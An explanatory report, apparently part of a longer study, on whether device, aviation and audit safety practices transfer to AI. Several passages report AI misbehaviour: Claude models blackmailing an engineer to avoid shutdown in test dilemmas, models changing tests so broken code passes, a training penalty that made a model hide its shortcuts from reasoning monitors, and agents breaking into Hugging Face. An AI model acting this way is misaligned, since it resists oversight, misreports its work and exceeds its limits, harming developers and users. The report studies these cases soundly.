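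In other uses, the correct answer arrives years later or never, but the maker can still check whether the model's inputs have changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* applies this to software that looks for diabetic eye disease. The maker periodically compares images from clinics with those from its original clinical validation. Such checks fit into makers' existing duty under EU device law to monitor a device's performance throughout its life and identify any corrective or preventive action it needs.

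Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested a monitor of this kind on hospital data for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, F and G:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

For example, if 60% of the original patients were under 65 and 35% of the new ones are, the gap at age 65 is 0.25. The test then determines whether a gap that large could easily arise by chance. The monitor runs the test on 34 measurements and uses a stricter threshold for each, because running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. The monitor's score appears to be the share of measurements that have changed, so a score of 0.412 would mean that 14 of the 34 had changed.

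The researchers repeatedly drew batches of patients from the hospital that supplied the reference data and from a different one. With 25 patients in a batch, the score distinguished the two hospitals fairly well (0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With 100 or more, it distinguished them perfectly. At the threshold for a minor change, the monitor raised no false alarms on patients from the original hospital, and it caught every batch from the other hospital once batches reached 500 patients.

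Afdideh and colleagues separate the decision about whether to accept a new version from the alarm about the version already in use. In one test, they distorted the measurements of 100 patients. The retrained model passed its checks, but the monitor raised an alarm about the released model. Separating the two is sensible because rejecting an update does not help patients whose hospital is still running a failing model.

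The monitor detects only changes in the inputs, so it would miss the effect of a new treatment that changed which patients develop sepsis while their measurements looked the same. A change in the inputs can also be harmless, so an alarm should lead to an investigation, not an automatic recall. Babic and colleagues suggest a cheaper addition, in which makers would send FDA a quarterly report if the training data or the conditions of use had changed substantially.

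Post-market monitoring transfers with changes. The maker has to measure the model's performance across many users, because the users can't do it for themselves.

### Correcting a fault that has no location

The upside-down scans had a cause in ordinary code, so CAPA worked as intended. Suppose instead that the scans are the right way up, but the model misses thin bleeds close to the skull. Engineers can't find a faulty line of code to fix. They might suspect that the training data had too few such bleeds, add 2,000 more examples and retrain, but they would have to test the new model to find out whether they were right.

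*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether other training had encouraged it, or whether the safety training had left a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests the model could use software tools to act on its own.

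As a first remedy, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to the tests. They then tried better examples, more examples, and finally a different kind of training, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training added | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
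| The same, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two remedies did equally well on the test. Anthropic also runs separate automated audits that cover a wider range of situations. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, but the model trained on advice did better in an older version of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Its training included dilemmas like the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

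If Anthropic had checked its first remedy only by repeating the failed cases, it would have closed the investigation too early and lost a useful test, because a model trained on a test can pass it and still have the wider fault. Aircraft and device engineers can often rely on repeating the failed case, since a corrected wiring fault is unlikely to recur in a different setting. Checks on a trained model have to use situations that played no part in the repair.

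The quality of the advice also mattered. The researchers had a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. These are Anthropic's results on its own models, mostly older ones, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same corrective training can adopt different values if they first learned from different documents describing the intended behaviour. A remedy that worked on one model therefore needs to be checked again on the next.

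### When a correction hides the fault

Models that learn by trial and error sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task. A model asked to fix a program might change the test so that the broken program passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the shortcut often appears there, which makes it easier for engineers to catch.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

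If the run began with 1,000 shortcuts and the 26% increase applied to all of them, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. An engineer who measured success by what the model wrote would still have recorded a large improvement.

The run was small and not part of any production model, and the increase in shortcuts may have had other causes. The lack of mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning is easier to attribute to the penalty, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

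Researchers are also looking for better ways to find the causes of faults. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in trial-and-error training make a trait more common. If it works on the largest models, engineers could change the pressure that produced a fault instead of trying one dataset after another, though they would still have to check the result.

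Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) transfers to trained models with changes. The maker can look for causes in the data and the training, but it has to judge each remedy by evidence that the training couldn't have influenced. If it only trains the model until the original complaint stops, CAPA fails, but the maker will still record the repair as successful.

### Reporting serious incidents under the AI Act

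Article 73 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems a reporting duty similar to that of medical-device makers. Providers must notify national market surveillance authorities of serious incidents arising from the use of their systems (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by hiring software could qualify. For medical devices, which already have their own reporting rules, Article 73 covers only the breaches of fundamental rights.

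The provider must generally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of infrastructure. It must then investigate and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for trained models because a company that retrains its model immediately without keeping a copy destroys the main evidence.

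The European Commission originally expected these reporting rules, set out in Article 73, to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73's formal start date is arguable because it is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should follow the same timetable.

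Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the purposes of the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73. These aims can conflict, because a company that expects a penalty has a reason not to look closely for a link between its product and an injury. Aviation reduces the conflict by sending confidential reports to NASA and leaving enforcement to the FAA. Under Article 73, the authorities that receive the reports also enforce the Act. A separate confidential channel for engineers and users would complement the duty without weakening it.

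Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. It is unclear which incidents this duty covers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

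## Do audits and outside certification make products safer?

A randomised study in California showed that government inspections can reduce injuries. There is much less evidence that a quality certificate makes a product safer. Audits work badly when the company controls what the auditor sees, which is largely the case for the outsiders who now evaluate AI companies.

### Who does the checking

FDA sends its own investigators to medical-device makers. Since 2 February 2026 they have followed a new manual, which the law firm Ropes & Gray says particularly emphasizes the greatest risks to patients. Before a visit, investigators read injury reports, complaints and recalls for similar products, according to *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026). They begin the inspection with the company's risk file and use it to decide where to look.

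The manual divides a quality system into six areas: management, design, change control, purchasing, production, and measurement and improvement. Each area has one or more elements, such as software validation or complaint handling. Mullen and Baumhardt list 22 elements, plus one for sterile products. Investigators cover every element that applies when they inspect a plant for the first time or before one of the riskiest devices is approved. Most other inspections have to cover only one element per area, so a routine visit could cover 6 of the 22. What it finds depends heavily on which elements the investigator picks. At the head-scan company, for example, an investigator might examine design inputs but not software validation.

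FDA does not routinely inspect makers of the lowest-risk devices or companies in the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one outside audit serves several countries' regulators. It can still inspect either group if it suspects a problem.

Investigators can now also read a company's internal audits, management reviews and supplier audits, which the old rules kept out of routine inspections. Mullen and Baumhardt wonder whether companies will respond by putting less detail in their internal audits. That would be a loss, because an internal audit is useful only if its author writes down what is wrong.

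The EU relies on notified bodies, the outside assessors that its member states designate. A manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. For riskier medical devices, the notified body examines the quality system and technical documents, issues certificates, and returns at least once a year. It must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

In US aviation, manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. The FAA can authorise a company to appoint employees who approve designs and tests on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to replace them, but they stay on the company's payroll. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

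### What a sample can miss

No auditor reads everything. Suppose the head-scan company has thousands of change records and 5% of them lack a required test result. An auditor who picks 20 at random will find at least one bad record with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If 1% of the records are bad, the probability that the sample includes at least one bad record falls to 18%. If 20% are bad, it rises to almost 99%. A sample with no bad records is therefore good evidence that bad records are not widespread, but poor evidence that there are none.

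The calculation assumes that every change has a record and that the records are accurate. If an engineer changes the alarm threshold without recording it, no sample of change records will include that change, however large. Auditors can partly get around this by starting from the product, for example by comparing the software running in a hospital with the last approved version and asking the company to explain any difference.

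An audit of procedures also can't show whether the model detects bleeds in a particular hospital. Somebody has to test it there.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, draw a similar lesson from aerospace, where a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. They cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% the full system. Their own review found 58 documents about auditing how the parts of an AI system work together, and nearly two thirds of these proposed or described an approach rather than applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024, so it misses two years of work, but the results suggest that AI auditors had few tested methods to borrow at that point.

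### What researchers have measured

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

These results are encouraging for managers but provide little evidence about product safety, because the injuries were to workers, not customers. Matching also can't remove every difference between the groups. A well-run company may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to grow.

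*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, 2017) came closer to measuring product safety by linking FDA inspections of medical-device plants to later recalls. Inspection results helped to predict recalls, but they became less informative when the same investigator kept returning to the same plant, possibly because the investigator came to trust the staff or kept checking the same things. Rotating investigators is an obvious remedy.

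Other auditors show the same pattern. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories. Auditors reported fewer violations if one of them had audited the factory before, and also if the factory was paying for the audit. EU device law limits repeat audits, since a lead auditor should not normally audit the same maker for more than three years in a row, but it does not address payment by the maker.

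None of these studies shows that inspections prevent harm. The best evidence that they do is *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson. It compared 409 companies that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar companies that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected companies relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. Because the agency chose at random, the inspections are the most likely cause.

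It is unclear how far this result extends to AI. A workplace inspector can see that a saw is missing its guard and order the owner to fit one. Defects in a trained model can't be seen as directly, so inspections may help less unless they include tests.

Another experiment tested what happens when a company no longer picks and pays its auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Several changes were made at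 once, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect.

### PIP's two kinds of silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to at least 300,000 women worldwide. Its documents described an approved medical silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved silicone of its own.

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and examined its design documents. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2006, always with advance notice. Before the visits, PIP's staff hid the evidence of the unapproved silicone. The auditors found that the company's procedures agreed with its documents, but nobody checked the documents against the gel inside an implant.

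Auditors could have uncovered the fraud by comparing PIP's purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants it sold, or by cutting open an implant and analysing the gel, but not by sampling more of the same documents. However, in a 2017 case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. They had to take such steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply, so the check was weakest against a company that hid such evidence well.

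French inspectors discovered the silicone in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants had increased. Reports of ruptures and a government inspection caught what certification had missed. PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and French courts disagreed for years about its liability before an appeal court found it negligent in 2021. The EU's response included the rule about surprise visits every five years.

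An AI company could commit a similar fraud with data. The head-scan company might document 50,000 scans labelled by specialists, then train its model on cheaper labels from untrained workers. An auditor who read only the data specification would see nothing wrong. Just as an auditor could check PIP's purchases, an auditor here could compare payments to the specialists with the number of labels, and the files used in the training run with the files in the approved dataset. Auditing transfers to trained models if the auditor also checks that the model was trained on the documented data.

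### The rating that nobody reopened

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft repeatedly activated MCAS, and both aircraft crashed. Davis and colleagues put the total deaths at 346.

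Boeing rated the effect of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within a few seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled this out, because aviation rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Its engineers did not adequately revisit the rating, and some FAA staff reviewing the aircraft did not know about the increase. The US House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) describes an early simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who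 worked on the FAA's behalf knew about that test but did not tell the FAA.

Delegation made the mistake harder to catch in two ways. The people with the relevant knowledge worked for the company that wanted the approval. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported potential undue pressure. The FAA also had too few people to repeat the analysis, so once it accepted the "major" rating, later checks started from that rating.

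An auditor could miss the same kind of mistake at the head-scan company. The company might assume in its risk calculation that radiologists will notice a bleed the software misses. The arithmetic, signatures and test results could all be correct, and patients could still be hurt if tired radiologists rely on the flags. To find the problem, an auditor would have to watch radiologists using the software.

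Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it and penalises companies that pressure them. Congress kept delegation in place, which was probably the right decision, since government staff without detailed knowledge of the design could easily have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots too.

### Four bolts and no record

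On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an exit opening that the airline doesn't use. Nobody died. NTSB investigators found that four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving had been missing since the aircraft left the factory.

The NTSB's final report (2025) traces the accident to a repair in September 2023, when workers opened the plug to reach damaged rivets. Boeing's procedure required staff to record the removal of any part, and that record would have prompted an inspection once the part was back in place. Nobody made the record, so nobody inspected the plug, and it left the factory without its bolts.

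The NTSB put the main blame on Boeing, for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers well enough to follow the procedure consistently. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits and enforcement had failed to make Boeing correct repeated, systemic problems with the same procedure.

Delegation doesn't explain this accident. Since 2019 the FAA had itself issued the certificate that clears each new MAX to fly, so its own staff, not Boeing's, cleared this plane. By the time they did, interior panels covered the place where the bolts should have been, and a final check can't make up for a missing record when the defect is hidden.

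AI developers have a comparable problem when an engineer makes a quick fix to a dataset or a monitoring program outside the normal procedure. They have a better remedy than Boeing had. Missing bolts do not stop an aircraft production line, but software can block a model's training or release unless every file matches an approved version, so a missing record stops the work automatically.

After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks examining 737 production. Boeing failed 33 of its 89 product audits, according to *The New York Times*. The result is damning for Boeing, but it also shows that auditors can find many problems when they look hard. Earlier auditors had either not looked hard enough or their findings had not led to repairs.

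### How much credit does certification deserve?

Flying has become much safer under this imperfect system. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger's risk of dying fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from certification. Engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and weather radar and navigation improved over the same decades. No large airline industry has operated without certification, so there is nothing to compare the record with.

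Airlines around the world fly much the same Boeing and Airbus models, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times the risk in the safest group. Approval of the aircraft's design can't explain that gap, which probably comes from differences in maintenance, pilot training, airports and the quality of national oversight. This suggests that approving a product once contributes less to safety than continuing to check how people operate it.

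Certification still lets regulators make a whole industry apply a safety lesson. After the 1974 TWA crash near Dulles, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Without the rule, some airlines would have put off installing it. A company that expects an inspection also has a reason to fix problems beforehand, and those fixes never appear in the auditor's findings. Famous failures such as PIP and the MAX are therefore a biased sample, because they leave out the defective products that makers withdrew before the auditor arrived.

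### Systems that EU providers assess themselves

Providers that carry out their own conformity assessment under the AI Act check their quality system and technical documents, sign a declaration and register the system. No outsider takes part. Among the Act's sensitive uses, this applies to AI for

- critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity and water
- schools and universities, including marking and admissions
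- hiring and managing workers
- credit scoring, some insurance and public benefits
- police work, migration and the courts.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or equivalent EU specifications, for the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise a notified body must review the system, and that body can obtain the training data and, as a last resort, the trained model. The only standard the EU has harmonised so far covers quality management, so applying it isn't enough to allow self-assessment. AI in medical devices and other regulated products goes through the assessment that the product law requires.

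A company that assesses its own hiring software has less outside oversight than Boeing's delegated engineers, who answered to an FAA office that followed the project from the start. National authorities can inspect the company's documents after the sale and order it to withdraw the software, but they will usually need a reason to look. They may never get one if, for example, the software discriminates in ways that individual applicants can't detect.

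The case for self-assessment is that notified bodies have little experience with AI, and that requiring them to assess every system would create long queues. This is a fair argument for allowing self-assessment temporarily. It would be more convincing if authorities also tested a few randomly chosen self-assessed systems each year, since random inspections reduced injuries in California.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

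AI companies have begun to invite outside evaluators in, although no law specifies how they should do this. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it, and because the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation, so a test of the finished model would have come too late. The argument is sound, although Apollo Research offers this kind of evaluation and benefits if companies accept it.

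Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit evaluator of advanced AI models, now had staff working inside the company with "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce. The table takes Anthropic's terms from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and a report by Dmytro Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

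| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many test transcripts and safety case documents |
| Payment | None, but free use of AI models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what falls into those categories | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
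| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's arrangement is more open on paper, though the company has a right to redact. METR's first report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

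Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data over eleven weeks. They also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check halfway through. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

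METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. So although it takes no money from Anthropic, it still depends on the company for access, much as PIP's auditors depended on PIP as a customer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI's arrangement falls short of that. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable". OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether they get any access beyond what was agreed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for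 such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are especially restrictive about conversations with employees. If an employee tells the team about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

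The four groups do not all have the same job. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This work may well make the models safer, but it isn't an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and the description fits.

Even so, the new terms are better than the old ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. Outside review can also change what a company tells the public. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to the risk report.

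None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings and can delay a release, so Transluce's work could lead to a delay. METR's main power at Anthropic is to publish.

Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks, fails on this point. Examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change what it does. A bank can't choose its examiners, narrow their questions or redact their findings before the regulator sees them. National banks in the United States pay fees that fund their regulator, but the fees are compulsory, even after a bad report. Who pays the evaluator therefore matters less than whether the company can choose the evaluator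 and end the arrangement.

Outside evaluation transfers to AI with changes, because evaluators need access to models during development and need to see how the company uses them internally. Governments would probably have to guarantee that access. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. The Gujarat experiment offers one model, in which companies pay into a common fund and someone else assigns the evaluators and rechecks some of their work.

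## Can these regimes cover general-purpose models?

Hazard analysis, test sampling and approval all depend on knowing what a product is for, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Regulators can partly make up for this by regulating each product that a company builds on the model and by testing the model itself for dangerous abilities. Both approaches focus mainly on the moment of sale, which is too late if a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

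### What disappears without an intended use

The head-scan company can work out the risk of a missed bleed because it knows that its patients are in an emergency department, waiting for a radiologist. A chatbot's developer knows much less about how its product is being used. Suppose that 1% of the quantities in the chatbot's answers are wrong. A wrong quantity in a recipe would ruin a cake, but a wrong dose of a blood thinner could kill a nurse's patient. The developer can measure the error rate, but it can't score how severe an error would be or how likely it is to cause harm, because both depend on what the user is doing.

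Random sampling also tests rare subjects poorly. Suppose the developer draws 10,000 test prompts at random from real conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is about the dose of a drug. The sample will contain about ten such prompts. If the model answers all ten correctly, its error rate on doses could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that error rate would get ten in a row right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A billion prompts would include a million about doses, so the test result would be consistent with 260,000 wrong answers. The developer can add more questions about doses, but someone has to think of doses first, and of every other subject where mistakes are dangerous.

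An approval also has to be limited to an intended use. That use determines what misuse the maker should foresee, what warnings it must give and what changes it may make without seeking approval again. Describing a model's intended use as "helps adults with lawful tasks" would rule out hardly any hazards. A notice that the chatbot does not give medical advice is more specific, but the developer knows that people describe their symptoms to it anyway.

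### Regulating the use or the model

The EU's AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and the systems built on them. If a hospital turns a general-purpose chatbot into a system for deciding which emergency patients to see first, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The system now has an intended use, so the hospital can analyse its hazards and choose representative tests. Regulating the system is the better approach for harms that depend on the setting, such as errors in triage or unfair hiring.

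Regulating a product by its declared use doesn't help when nobody declares that use. A patient may ask a chatbot whether a headache is serious, even though neither its developer nor any other company offered it as a medical product. This approach also doesn't cover someone who wants help attacking a power grid, since no company sells an application for that.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, addresses the second problem. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must consider four dangers: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It works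 out how each could lead to harm, tests the relevant abilities and compares the results with risk tiers it defined beforehand. Then it decides whether the risk is acceptable with its safeguards in place, and reports to the Commission's AI Office. The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May covers the same four areas and also addresses California's law on advanced AI.

The steps resemble those of ISO 14971, but the developer starts from what somebody could do with the model instead of its intended use, so the analysis is possible without one. But it leaves out much of the risk. The risk from a model that can write an attack program, for example, also depends on how many people want one and how well their targets defend themselves. Developers define their own tiers, much as carmakers choose their own acceptable risk under ISO 21448. The computing threshold is crude because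 better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's own risk rules, unlike the legal ones, don't depend on such thresholds.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) calls these two kinds of work "upstream" (on the model) and "downstream" (on its applications). Neither covers the patient with the headache, whose question is too ordinary for the code and belongs to no declared application. One remedy would be to treat common use as intended use. If a million people a week ask a chatbot about their medicines, the developer could have to test it for that purpose, whatever its terms of service say. There is some precedent, since FDA can look beyond a device's label, for example to its advertising, when deciding what the maker intends.

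### Software of unknown provenance

A product built on someone else's model does have an intended use, but the company that builds it didn't make its most important part. Device makers have long had a milder version of this problem with operating systems and databases. IEC 62304 calls such components "software of unknown provenance", meaning that they weren't developed for the device or that their development records are missing. In all but the lowest-risk software, a maker that uses such a component must record the exact version, write down what the component has to do, review the supplier's list of known faults, consider how a failure could hurt someone, and plan how to handle updates.

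Suppose the head-scan company adds a feature that turns the radiologist's report into a letter to the patient's family doctor. The feature uses a general-purpose model that runs on its supplier's computers.

| The maker's task | With a database | With the supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | A release number always refers to the same code | A product name may refer to a different model next month, unless the supplier offers dated versions |
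| State the requirements | Return each record exactly as stored | Never leave out a bleed or change a dose |
| Review known faults | A list of bugs, with the conditions that trigger each | Error rates on general tests, with few conditions |
| Manage updates | The maker chooses when to install them | The supplier chooses, and eventually withdraws old versions |

The requirements are manageable. If the company allows a serious error in at most one letter in 1,000, then by the rule of three it needs to check about 3,000 test letters and find no serious errors. Comparing the letters with the original reports takes 100 hours at two minutes each. If the supplier replaces the model six times a year, the work grows to 600 hours a year, on dates that the company doesn't choose. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the company will be using a model it hasn't tested.

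The company can ask for a contract that keeps a dated version available for a fixed period. It could also choose an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, and run it on its own computers for as long as it likes. Either option lets the company control which version it uses, but neither produces a useful list of known faults. The company can make that list less important by giving the model less to do. For example, ordinary software could copy the diagnosis and the doses into the letter, so the model writes only the sentences around them.

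The rules for software of unknown provenance therefore transfer, with changes, if the model's version stays fixed. They fail if the supplier can replace the model without telling the company, because the company's file will still describe the old model, even if it is complete.

### Safety cases, from Piper Alpha to Nimrod

AI developers may have borrowed the safety case more eagerly than any other practice. It suits them because the developer has to explain why its own system is safe enough, so a regulator doesn't need to know the right rules in advance.

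Safety cases developed in Britain's nuclear and chemical industries. In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations followed in 1992.

Engineers often write a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A very short one for a general-purpose model might read:

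- **Claim:** The model does not enable an unskilled attacker to shut down a hospital's computers.
- **Argument:** The attack has one step that an unskilled person can't do alone, and the model can't do it either.
- **Evidence:** Specialists gave the model 200 realistic versions of that step, and it failed every time.

Setting out the case this way makes its weak points easier to find. After 200 failures, the model's success rate could still be 1.5%, and an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 15 times. The evidence supports only a claim about a single attempt, so the developer needs more tests or a safeguard that blocks repeated attempts. A reviewer should also ask whether the specialists got the best performance out of the model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives a much fuller argument of this type that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

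A safety case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier with the Ministry of Defence and an outside adviser, QinetiQ.

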